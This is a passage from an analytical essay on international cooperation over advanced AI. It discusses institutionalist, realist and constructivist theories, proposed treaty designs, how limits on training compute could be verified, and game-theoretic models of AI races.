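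The simplest way to make a promise worth keeping is to ensure that the parties will deal with each other again. Suppose a government gains 10 by cheating today but loses 3 in every later year because others stop cooperating with it. By the fourth year after cheating, it is worse off than if it had been honest. Oye points out that leaders in their last term may care little about losses that far away. He also describes how dividing a deal into steps can make the future count for more. A buyer and seller who exchange $30 billion for a billion barrels of oil all at once will both be tempted to cheat, but they will be much less tempted if they trade in a series of deliveries and payments. Two AI powers could likewise begin with a loose limit and tighten it only after each had confirmed that the other was complying.

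Retaliation works only if states can recognise cheating, and Keohane considers information the most important thing a regime provides. He compares governments to people buying used cars. A buyer who can't tell a sound car from a bad one offers a low price or walks away, so honest sellers lose sales too. Governments discount the promises of secretive states in the same way. Keohane infers that open governments have an advantage in making agreements that closed ones can't copy, even though open governments leak and send mixed messages. In AI, this kind of openness conflicts with security, because a laboratory that locks down its work to keep out spies also makes it harder for its government to prove that it is keeping a promise.

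Regimes also make bargaining easier. General rules save governments from renegotiating every question, and a permanent organisation gives them somewhere to meet and staff to help them. Grouping issues together lets them trade a concession on one for a gain on another. Keohane adds that such trades usually leave one ministry worse off, and it will resist, so they are easier when the same ministry handles both issues. Exchanging chip exports for inspection rights would be hard in this respect because it would involve officials responsible for trade, defence and intelligence.

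Linkage also helps with enforcement. In one of Keohane's examples, a government is under pressure to protect its makers of nuts and bolts from imports, but it holds back because its semiconductor firms might lose their foreign markets if it broke the trade rules. The regime has no enforcement body, so its members have to impose any penalty. Its rules define which responses are legitimate, which helps keep a small breach from turning into a general trade war.

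In practice, members often fail to punish violations. Keohane notes that by the early 1980s members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main post-war trade treaty, had used its retaliation provisions only once, and without success. Retaliation also harms the state that carries it out, so each victim would rather leave it to another. Keohane puts more weight on reputation, because a state known for breaking promises will find it harder to get good terms later. But he notes that reputation restrains a state only if others can see what it did and still have the power to respond. If a secret AI training run gave its owner a decisive advantage, other states could do neither.

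Keohane finds that regimes are easier to keep than to create. Once officials know one another and are used to sharing information, governments are reluctant to give that up. Starting a regime usually takes a dominant state or a severe crisis, such as the 1970s oil crisis, which led importing countries to found the International Energy Agency. If governments will build an AI regime only after a disaster, premise 5, that there is time for institutions to form, holds only if they survive the first one.

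### Relative gains and the fatal breach

Joseph Grieco made the best-known realist reply in 1988, arguing that Keohane and the political scientist Robert Axelrod had concentrated on cheating and overlooked the risk that a partner who keeps every promise may still gain more from the deal and use that advantage later. Grieco expressed the value of an agreement to a state as *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* measures how much the state minds the gap. The research agreement that would add 4 per cent to one country's output and 8 per cent to its rival's is worth 4 − 4*k* to the first country, which will refuse if *k* is greater than 1. Grieco expected *k* to be higher between old enemies than between allies.

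Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this obstacle shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. Suppose two states would each gain 10 from a deal, and each cares only about how it does compared with the average of all other states. If they are the only two states, the deal is worth nothing to either, because neither moves ahead. If nine other states stay outside the deal, each member gains 10 while the other ten states gain an average of 1 each, so the member comes out 9 ahead. A state that refuses such deals will fall behind those that accept them.

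Snidal's reply is weakest for the most important case here, the contest over advanced AI, because that contest is close to a two-player game. The reply is stronger for middle-ranking countries, which have good reason to join an agreement that gives them access to AI. For the two leaders, negotiators would have to narrow the gap in their gains, for example by compensating whichever side gave up more. That would be hard in a joint slowdown, given NIPP's objection that China would use the time to catch up.

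Robert Powell, also in 1991, asked why states should care about relative gains. In his model they want only their own prosperity, but a state that gains more today may be able to attack successfully tomorrow. Unequal gains prevent cooperation when war would do the attacker little enough damage to be tempting, but states stop worrying about who gained more when war would be too destructive to be worth starting. On this view, *k* changes with the military situation. Applied to AI, Powell's argument makes cooperation depend on premise 1. The United States can tolerate a deal that helps China somewhat more if nuclear deterrence will survive a rival's breakthrough, but even a slight gap might be intolerable if AI could cancel deterrence.

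Cheating remains a problem even when the gains are equal. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (winter 1994–95), John Mearsheimer argued that institutions largely reflect the distribution of power and have little independent influence. He thought military agreements were especially fragile, because a state that is cheated may be defeated before it can respond. Oye is more hopeful about cooperation but makes a similar distinction. Military budgeting resembles a repeated game, because one year's increase barely changes the next year's choices, while a surprise attack is closer to a game played once, because it changes what the victim can do afterwards. Breaking a limit on AI would resemble a budget increase if AI improved gradually, and a surprise attack if a few weeks of cheating could produce superintelligence.

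Keohane's evidence that institutions matter is that governments often obey rules they find inconvenient. The United States followed the Bretton Woods monetary rules for several years while they restricted its freedom of action, then broke them in August 1971. The example supports both sides, and it comes from an area in which no government feared for its survival. It does not show that a state would respect a limit on AI once it believed that a rival was about to win.

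### Four designs

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a survey of 47 proposals for international AI institutions and describes others that draw on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's climate panel or the physics laboratory CERN. Existing forums have mostly produced commitments that are not legally binding (soft law). The four designs below would go further, and they differ in what they would restrict.

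| Design | What it would limit | Who would check | What would happen to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style agency | Dangerous AI development, while allowing civilian use | International inspectors | The agency reports the breach and governments choose the penalty |
| Certification of jurisdictions | Civilian AI in countries with inadequate regulation | An international body that assesses national regulators | Loss of access to chips and export markets |
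| Halt | Large training runs and some research | Parties and inspectors who track chips and how they are used | Sanctions, and in the last resort sabotage or force |
| Cartel | Military AI that outsiders can't tell from civilian AI | Auditors appointed by the members | Exclusion from technology, markets and security guarantees |

The most familiar model is nuclear inspection. The IAEA checks whether states have diverted nuclear material from civilian use and reports breaches to the UN Security Council. An equivalent for AI would let countries use the technology while inspectors looked for dangerous projects. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think the comparison is fundamentally flawed. They argue that states could accept nuclear inspections because a visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, whereas inspectors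 of a large AI model would need its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it.

The seriousness of this objection depends on what inspectors examine. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) looks for the stage of AI development at which outsiders could best tell civilian from military work. Finished models and the inputs used to build them are both ambiguous, but Hickey considers computing power the most promising input. An agency that counted chips and measured their use would need to know far fewer of a country's secrets than one that studied its models. It would have to apply the same limit to civilian and military projects, because it couldn't tell them apart.

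In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues made an early proposal to enforce AI rules through trade. An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, instead of individual companies, by checking whether their regulators met an agreed standard. Members would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries specialised chips. International bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering already put pressure on national regulators in a similar way. The design follows Keohane closely because it uses linkage to make compliance profitable. A company that moved to a lax country to escape the rules would lose customers. But the scheme applies only to civilian AI, so it would not cover a secret government project, which is what worries realists most.

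Advocates of a halt think better regulation would not be enough. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to start by building an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere if governments decide to. A state could support this without agreeing that a halt was necessary, since the monitoring involved would also help against terrorism. Barnett and Scher themselves expect a halt to be necessary, and think it might have to last decades before researchers understood AI well enough to continue safely.

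Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three alternatives. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium if states deter one another by threatening sabotage, and high if the United States races or governments leave companies largely alone. They rate the risk of war as low under a halt, but high under sabotage threats or an American race. These ratings are their own judgements, and those for a halt assume that it works. A halt that broke down after driving research underground could be much worse. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to achieve and would delay the benefits of AI.

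In November 2025 the same institute published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computing, as well as research that advanced towards superintelligence or made the limits harder to check. They could respond to a dangerous breach with measures ranging from sanctions to force. In this respect the draft resembles deterrence by sabotage, although it would define in advance what counted as a provocation. Two proposals from 2026 also rely on agreement between governments: the philosopher William MacAskill's plan for a global convention, and *AI 2040: Plan A* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

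### The cartel

Drawing on their earlier comparison of 24 weapon technologies, Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control for AI is almost impossible because its civilian and military uses are so entangled. They add that AI could make other weapons hard to control for the same reason. A crewless warship, for example, needs no cabins or life-support systems, so it may look just like a crewless cargo ship. Rather than limits on AI itself, they propose a "cartel" of the leading states and companies that would keep military systems visibly different from civilian ones.

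Members of the cartel that Vaynman and Volpe describe could require military AI to run on special chips or isolated networks, carry a digital watermark and explain its decisions in a form that people can check. Auditors would confirm that these features worked. States outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to obtain advanced military AI or security guarantees. Vaynman and Volpe's model for the cartel is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporters that refused to sell India sensitive nuclear technology until the group granted India an exemption in 2008.

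They use a historical example to show that policy can create such a distinction. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos in remote areas, while the space rockets stayed above ground and kept their liquid fuel. But the superpowers did this to protect their missiles from attack, and a satellite can photograph a silo. A watermark is easier to evade because a cheat can leave it off. Auditors would then have to search civilian data centres for unmarked military systems, an intrusion the cartel is supposed to avoid.

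A small club is easier to run than a universal treaty. One of Oye's reasons is that a larger group is more likely to include a state that cares little about the future or can't control its own bureaucracy. But a smaller group produces smaller benefits and gives outsiders a reason to undermine it. Oye adds that a ban on exports can fail if a single supplier keeps exporting. The cartel would therefore need China as a member. Vaynman and Volpe think even an agreement between the United States and China would be too narrow, since other states and private companies also have significant capabilities.

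Proponents of the cartel expect companies to join out of self-interest. Timber firms accept inspection of their forests because certified wood sells for more and some large retailers won't buy anything else. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments buy a great deal of AI, especially for their armed forces, and could likewise require suppliers to meet the cartel's standards.

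Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the plan would fail if anyone could keep a secret lead for long or if cheating brought more than a limited advantage. In particular, it would fail if the first state to build AGI gained the power to eliminate its rivals. They expect to avoid these problems because they think the leading countries will reach each milestone at about the same time. The cartel therefore suits a world in which AI is important but not decisive. It would also do little about loss of control, because a military system can be clearly labelled, run on separate hardware and still pursue goals that its makers did not intend.

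### Checking a limit on training runs

Any agreement that restricts the most powerful AI would need a limit that inspectors can measure. Most proposals count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The total is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the training time. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40 per cent of that speed, the formula gives the training times below.

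| Chips available | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |
| 16 | 495 years | 50 years | 5 years |

The top and middle rows show why inspectors would not have to find every chip. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a state that had hidden 1,000 chips would need eight years to exceed it. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a much lower limit of 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4 (2023). The draft would therefore require owners to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a monitored site. As the bottom row shows, a smaller cluster would take about five years or more to reach the limit.

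Verification would begin with the chips. A handful of companies design and manufacture nearly all of the most advanced ones, using equipment from very few suppliers. Governments could require these companies to record each chip's serial number, buyer and location, and to report any resale. Inspectors would then visit data centres and compare the chips they found with the register. The hardest part would be accounting for chips sold before the register existed, including those already smuggled.

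The next step is to look for undeclared data centres. A site with 100,000 chips needs more than 100 megawatts of electricity and large cooling systems, which satellites and power companies' records can reveal. A site with 1,000 chips needs only about as much power as a large office building. Intelligence agencies might still find it through purchases, intercepted messages or informers, but an agreement that depended on finding every site of that size would be fragile.

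Inspectors must also check what declared chips are doing, because a legal data centre that serves customers could also train a forbidden model. Under a method Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors could later rerun small parts of the training to check whether the recorded steps produced those snapshots. They could do this on computers that both sides had examined and guarded, so that the model never left the site. A cruder method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips, since training a large model requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering customers' questions usually requires less.

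Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six largely independent ways of checking how developers use large numbers of chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat all six. If each had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation and they were fully independent, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. But Baker and colleagues stress that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these devices. A government would also be relying on equipment that its rival's best hackers had a strong incentive to attack.

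This work partly answers Vaynman and Volpe on premise 3, that states can verify limits without exposing secrets. Counting chips and checking small samples of computation reveals much less than handing over a model. These checks would still reveal where a country keeps its most valuable computers, which would help an enemy bomb or sabotage them. Armed forces would also have to admit inspectors to their data centres, or agree to have none above the limit.

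### Why a limit on computing power would weaken

The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and the relationship changes as methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Suppose this trend continued, and a model trained with 10²⁶ operations was just powerful enough to be dangerous when an agreement began. A state with 1,000 hidden chips would at first need eight years to train such a model. Two years into the agreement, it could train an equally capable one in about a year, and after four years in about six weeks. Inspectors would then have to find clusters that they could safely have ignored at the start.

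This calculation is only an illustration. The estimate was very uncertain, and a halt might slow progress by scattering research teams and ending open publication, while AI that can do AI research might speed progress up. Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but each reduction would bring more universities, companies and ordinary users under inspection. Eventually dangerous systems might run on hardware that people own for other purposes, and inspectors could no longer use the register of specialised chips to locate them.

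A ban on research into better methods would address the cause, but it would be far harder to verify, because a small team can develop an idea with a few computers and carry it across a border in their heads. Governments would have to watch individual scientists, and an authoritarian state could more easily watch its own citizens than let foreigners check that it had done so.

Limits on training don't restrict the use of a dangerous model that already exists. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than creating it, so someone who stole one could use it without breaking the training limit. Developers can also improve a model with little computing power after its main training, or make it more capable by giving it longer to work on each problem. An agreement would therefore also have to cover security and everyday use, which means monitoring many more computers.

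Detecting and responding to a breach quickly matters as much as detecting it at all. If inspectors discover a breach after three months and governments argue for another six, the agreement deters only a cheat who needs longer than nine months. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem, and try to ensure that a state would need more time to build a bomb than others would need to react. For AI, nobody knows how much time a cheat would need. There is good reason to think that states could use present methods to verify a limit on the largest training runs for some years, if they first invested in the technology, but not permanently. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

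A temporary limit leaves open who would control superintelligence once someone could build it. Deudney and Singh argue for mutual constitutional restraint, which goes beyond treaty inspection. The reasoning comes from Daniel Deudney's earlier book *Bounding Power* (2007), which argues that people need protection both from the violence of anarchy and from a ruler strong enough to end anarchy by force. Deudney thought the early United States avoided both dangers because its member states bound one another through a shared constitution and divided power so that nobody could seize all of it. For superintelligence, this would mean that no government, company or leader could command it alone, and that the parties would build the checks before any of them had a decisive lead. The proposal is meant to address the danger of a coup or a global dictatorship, which an agreement about chips could leave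 untouched. It would also be much harder for rival governments to accept than inspection, since they would have to share authority over their most powerful technology. The American union broke down in 1861 even though its states had a common language and had fought a war on the same side.

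## The constructivist argument: norms, identities and how threats are described

Rival governments are unlikely to share authority over superintelligence while they regard each other as enemies. Realists and liberal institutionalists mostly take that hostility as given and look for ways to cope with it. Constructivists ask how governments came to see each other that way and whether they could stop. Their advice is therefore about how people describe AI and the countries that build it. It depends on premise 4, that norms and shared descriptions change what states want.

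### Anarchy without a fixed logic

Waltz wrote that "wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them". Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, replies that this explains only why war is possible. A state also needs a motive to attack, and anarchy does not provide one. But two states can create that motive if they keep preparing for the worst, because each teaches the other to expect an attack.

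Wendt (1999), in *Three cultures of anarchy*, observes that five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. He distinguishes three cultures, named after Hobbes, Locke and Kant, in which states mainly treat one another as enemies, rivals and friends respectively. The last column of the table extends his scheme to AI.

| Culture | Role | Use of force | Likely reaction to the other state's AI breakthrough |
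|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbesian | Enemy | Without limit | Attack, or catch up at any cost |
| Lockean | Rival | To gain an advantage, but not to destroy the other | Compete harder |
| Kantian | Friend | None between friends, who join forces against outside threats | Ask to share the benefits and help to manage the danger |

The United States and China are closest to being rivals today. They trade, keep embassies in each other's capitals and accept each other's right to exist. The idea of a decisive advantage undermines this relationship, because a rival that could disarm everyone else would be as frightening as an enemy. On Wendt's account, persuading the two governments that the winner of an AI race will rule the world pushes them from rivalry towards enmity.

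Constructivism is not necessarily hopeful, since enemies share ideas too. Each knows that the other expects an attack, and both plan accordingly. Wendt also distinguishes three degrees to which states absorb a norm. They may follow it because others force them to, because it serves their interests, or because they think it is right. A government might keep to a limit on AI because rivals would sabotage a forbidden project, because trading partners would punish it, or because its officials thought it wrong to build a machine that nobody could control. Only the last motive would still restrain a government that could cheat unnoticed. But states can absorb hostility just as deeply, and Wendt expects deeply held ideas to be the hardest to change.

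In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), the book that contains this chapter, Wendt gives four causes of change from one culture to another: interdependence, common fate, growing similarity and self-restraint. Loss of control would be a common fate, because it would ruin Americans and Chinese alike. Self-restraint matters because a state will not tie its security to a partner it expects to take advantage of it. Wendt also accepts that in some emergencies, which he compares to a hotel fire, material facts leave ideas little influence on what people do. An AI project on the verge of disarming a nuclear power might be such an emergency.

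### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages, each with its own actors and motives.

| Stage | Who promotes the norm | Why people or states adopt it | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Campaigners, or "norm entrepreneurs" | Empathy and belief in the cause | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States that already accept it, international organisations and campaign networks | Desire for legitimacy, conformity and esteem | Praise, criticism, rewards and sanctions |
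| Internalisation | Professions and officials | Habit | Training and routine |

Campaigners begin by changing how people see a familiar practice. The Swiss banker Henry Dunant witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Campaigners also need an organisation to work from, and an international rule usually helps because it defines violations and sets out how governments should respond.

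A norm moves from emergence to cascade at a tipping point, after which states adopt it even without pressure from their own citizens. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the tipping point rarely comes before a third of all states have accepted the norm. A third of today's United Nations members would be about 65. Campaigners for women's suffrage needed more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930, to win over the first twenty states, and another 48 followed in the next twenty years. The ban on land mines had the support of 60 states in May 1997 and 124 by December.

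Finnemore and Sikkink also call some states critical, meaning that a norm can't achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain produced land mines, so their support for a ban counted for more than that of a country that neither made nor used them. The ban spread without the United States and could still protect people wherever other armies gave up their mines. But a norm against superintelligence could fail even if 190 governments adopted it, because one remaining country could build the system the others had renounced.

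A norm's content also affects whether it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink report that campaigns do best when they seek to protect innocent people from bodily harm with an obvious cause, or demand legal equality. This might explain why campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a temperance campaign, organised by many of the same people, did not. Norms also spread more easily when they are clear and connected to existing ones. Campaigners against loss of control over AI have no photographs of victims, and the chain of events they warn about is long and disputed. Their task is easier where AI involves something most states already forbid, such as biological weapons.

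Norms become habits largely through professional training. Doctors and soldiers, for example, learn their profession's values along with its techniques. A norm against uncontrollable AI would have become a habit if engineers did not consider building such a system, just as surgeons do not consider operating drunk.

### Experts who teach governments their interests

When a problem is new and technical, governments may not know what their interests are. The political scientist Peter Haas studied epistemic communities, networks of experts who share values, standards of evidence, a view of cause and effect and a policy goal. Governments turn to them for knowledge they lack. Haas's best-known case is the effort to clean up the Mediterranean from the 1970s onwards. Finnemore and Sikkink recount how ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies for the task and staff them with like-minded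 ecologists. The scientists could then help define what their countries wanted.

The closest equivalent in AI may be the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists. The statement from the group's 2024 meeting in Beijing, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), proposed several red lines, one of which was that AI should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.

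This network is weaker than the one Haas described. AI researchers disagree about how likely loss of control is, so governments can choose experts whose views suit them. Many of the best-informed researchers also work for the companies that build the systems. Professional training can also block a norm. For example, economists at the World Bank resisted projects to meet basic human needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

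### A national threat or a common one

In securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, called the referent object, and asks an audience to accept exceptional measures. The attempt succeeds if the audience is convinced, whether or not the danger is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies the theory to the American debate on AI.

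The referent object, meaning whatever is said to be under threat, is usually a nation. It can also be all of humanity, a case Buzan and Wæver call macrosecuritisation. They find that people unite more durably around nations and civilisations than around humanity, perhaps because a nation can define itself against foreigners. AI might be an exception, since campaigners can present the machine itself as the outsider.

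Nathan Sears used this theory to explain why great powers often fail to treat threats to everyone as their own. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a security policy centred on the survival of humanity. His later dissertation, whose abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, examines attempts to bring atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. Nobody has the authority to act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Sears concluded that they fail to act when they fear one another more than the common danger.

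He named three conditions that decide which fear prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, how strong the domestic groups that define threats are and what they want, and what leaders believe. The first two look unfavourable for AI, because China's rise has unsettled the balance of power, and armed forces and technology companies can gain from a contest. Campaigners have the best chance of changing the third. But realists and liberals would also point to power and domestic interests, so the three cases are only modest evidence that the way a threat is described affects the outcome. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, applies similar ideas to nuclear weapons, arguing that national-security language justifies deterrence and hides the alternative of protecting humanity as a whole.

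The same theory can therefore predict either a race or restraint. Amadori and colleagues compare a "dominance doctrine", in which the first state to build superintelligence overpowers the rest, with an "extinction doctrine", in which humanity loses control of it. Both assume rapid progress and immensely powerful systems. The main difference is whether the builders could stay in control. Governments that have read the same technical reports can disagree about this, and their answer determines whether they have reason to race or to seek a joint halt.

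Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells find both kinds of description in the 25 American texts they studied. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times in its report. About 11 per cent of the researchers' codes for the report concerned militarisation and 3 per cent concerned regulation. For President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, about 2 per cent concerned militarisation and 20 per cent regulation. Scientific organisations mostly described a danger to humanity, while Aschenbrenner's essays described a threat to the United States and the "free world". These differences do not show that the descriptions change policy, since a defence commission may write about adversaries because that is its job.

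Even a government that thinks only of its own nation may protect others. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that makes developers limit what their models can do in biology. The United States might also tighten security at AI companies to keep China from copying their models, which would make the models harder for terrorists to steal. These examples qualify Sears's argument, because they suggest that whom a government wants to protect may matter less than what it wants to protect them from. The United States and China have a common problem if both want protection from uncontrolled AI, but if they want protection from each other, each has reason to acquire AI first as a weapon.

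### What constructivists would advise

Constructivist reasoning suggests that leaders should stop describing AI development as a race. The word implies an opponent and a finish line, and it makes any pause look like defeat. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, has called the race story "the most dangerous fiction".

Campaigners would also try to create a stigma against building AI systems that their makers can't control, so that investors, engineers and officials would see it as shameful, much as most people now see the use of chemical weapons. Governments would accept this stigma more easily than one against advanced AI in general, because they could still take pride in leading the world in safe AI.

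Scientists in rival states should build ties before a crisis, so that each government already has advisers who know and trust their counterparts. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* recommends working through companies, laboratories and individual researchers because they are often freer to cooperate than governments. These contacts matter most if some participants later advise ministers or hold office.

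States should also agree on red lines early. Promising not to build something costs least before any army or company depends on it.

### Two public calls in 2025

Two public appeals in 2025 tried to start norms of this kind. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross and on ways to enforce them. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. In October the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and several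 Chinese scientists.

Both appeals belong to the emergence stage, because they came from individuals and organisations rather than states. The Statement on Superintelligence tried to persuade people to see superintelligence, which several companies openly pursue, as something governments should forbid rather than as an achievement. Support from the American left and right, and from China, shows that the idea can appeal to people with different politics. But the statement offers no test for when a system counts as superintelligent or when scientists have reached consensus. Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning implies that this vagueness will make the norm harder to spread.

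The red-lines call is also at the emergence stage, though it aims more directly at the kind of international rule that often precedes a cascade. It gave examples of limits, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command, but left the choice to governments. By early December 2026, no binding agreement of the kind it sought had entered into force. Dozens of governments would have to accept either norm for it to start a cascade, and they would have to include the United States and China for it to achieve its purpose.

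### Would norms restrain the states that matter?

Realists suspect that weak states merely adopt the norms that strong states choose. Finnemore and Sikkink accept that norms spread more easily when successful states hold them. But New Zealand, Australia and Finland were among the first to adopt women's suffrage, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. Petrova finds that the treaties against land mines and cluster munitions spread quickly although the United States, Russia and China opposed them, and argues that great-power opposition can even help a norm spread. Weaker states can therefore create norms. It is less clear that the strongest states will obey a norm that requires them to give up something they consider vital, as a norm against superintelligence would.

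A norm might also restrain only scrupulous developers. A stigma would probably have the most effect in countries with a free press and engineers who can safely resign in protest, which could leave the least careful developer in the lead. Constructivists can reply that authoritarian leaders want respect too. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a government's standing abroad affects its legitimacy at home, and cite research finding that some leaders changed their human rights policies to improve their image. But the desire for respect is weak protection if cheating might bring a decisive advantage. Inspections and penalties would also be needed, so that nobody had to trust a rival to comply voluntarily.

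Time is a harder problem. Campaigners against land mines founded their coalition in 1992 and won a treaty in 1997, only about five years later, but they could point to many thousands of injuries. If Brundage is right about how soon AI will match people at most computer work, even five years may be too long. A serious accident could speed things up, but only if it persuaded governments to act and they could still recover from it.

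Critics also complain that constructivists can explain any outcome after it happens. If two states race, constructivists can say the states saw each other as enemies, and if they stop, that they recognised a common fate. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that scholars can't yet predict when a norm will reach its tipping point. But they propose measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, by studying how states justify what they do.

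The constructivist argument can be tested. American and Chinese leaders might come to describe superintelligence as a common danger, in private papers as well as speeches, but keep racing as hard as before. If they did not try to hide or excuse the racing, and other states did not object, that would count heavily against the argument. So would evidence that leaders' descriptions of AI changed only after shifts in military or economic power, because the descriptions would then look like a result of those shifts. Historians could run these tests better than today's observers, since governments keep the relevant papers secret for decades.

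### Who benefits from talk of catastrophe?

Some critics agree that descriptions of threats are powerful and therefore distrust the people who promote them. Burton argues in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines* that talk of existential threat from AI serves political and commercial purposes, including raising money for military AI. Bareis and Ackerl think the story of catastrophic AI is already influencing policy and could lock governments into particular choices.

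Others ask who has the right to speak for humanity. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call the dominant approach to existential risk undemocratic because it reflects the values of a minority and suits elites who are adding to the danger. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question whether a policy like the one Sears proposed would protect humanity or globalise power.

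Companies can gain from these warnings, since calling a product dangerous also advertises how powerful it is, but that motive is no evidence about whether AI would escape control. The critics are more persuasive about the warnings' political effects. People who believe they face extinction may accept secrecy, surveillance or the use of force, and no electorate can vote out those who claim to act for all humanity.

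Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather treat AI as a risk to manage than as an emergency. Under ordinary law, governments could require developers to report on training and test their models, as they already do for medicines and aircraft. But the two researchers think a system for registering, monitoring and controlling every model above a certain capability would probably require securitisation first. Advocates of a halt may therefore need to present AI as an emergency to get the controls they want, although doing so could also strengthen the military institutions most likely to see AI as a contest between nations.

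## Mathematical models of the race

The three schools disagree partly about how much a state would gain by winning an AI race, how bad losing control would be, and how sure a government can be about its rival. In a mathematical model, the modeller assigns a value to each of these quantities and calculates what a self-interested government would do. The results show which advice follows from which assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true. For example, a model that assumes the winner takes everything can't be used to test whether nuclear deterrence would survive.

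Sometimes ranking the outcomes is enough to identify the best choice. *Against racing to AGI* warns readers to trust the order of the numbers in its tables, not their size. But when an option is a gamble, such as accepting a risk of catastrophe for a better chance of winning, the best choice also depends on how much worse one outcome is than another.

### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

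Most later models start from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival, so at the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

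Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous in the model. The table applies their formulas to teams with maximum enmity, where the range of capabilities is twice as wide as the range of safety levels.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
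| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it will probably lose if it is careful. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts precautions to stay ahead if a rival is close behind, but can be careful if its lead is large. Public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is lower, but these incentives still complicate the case for openness between rivals.

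Much of this depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. A race is called decisive if a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning. In the main example, with two hostile states, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is very decisive. At the threshold where public knowledge becomes more dangerous, a state that gave up half of all possible precautions would beat an equally capable rival about 95 per cent of the time. In less decisive races public knowledge is safer, because skipping precautions gains little and states that find they are far apart in capability compete less.

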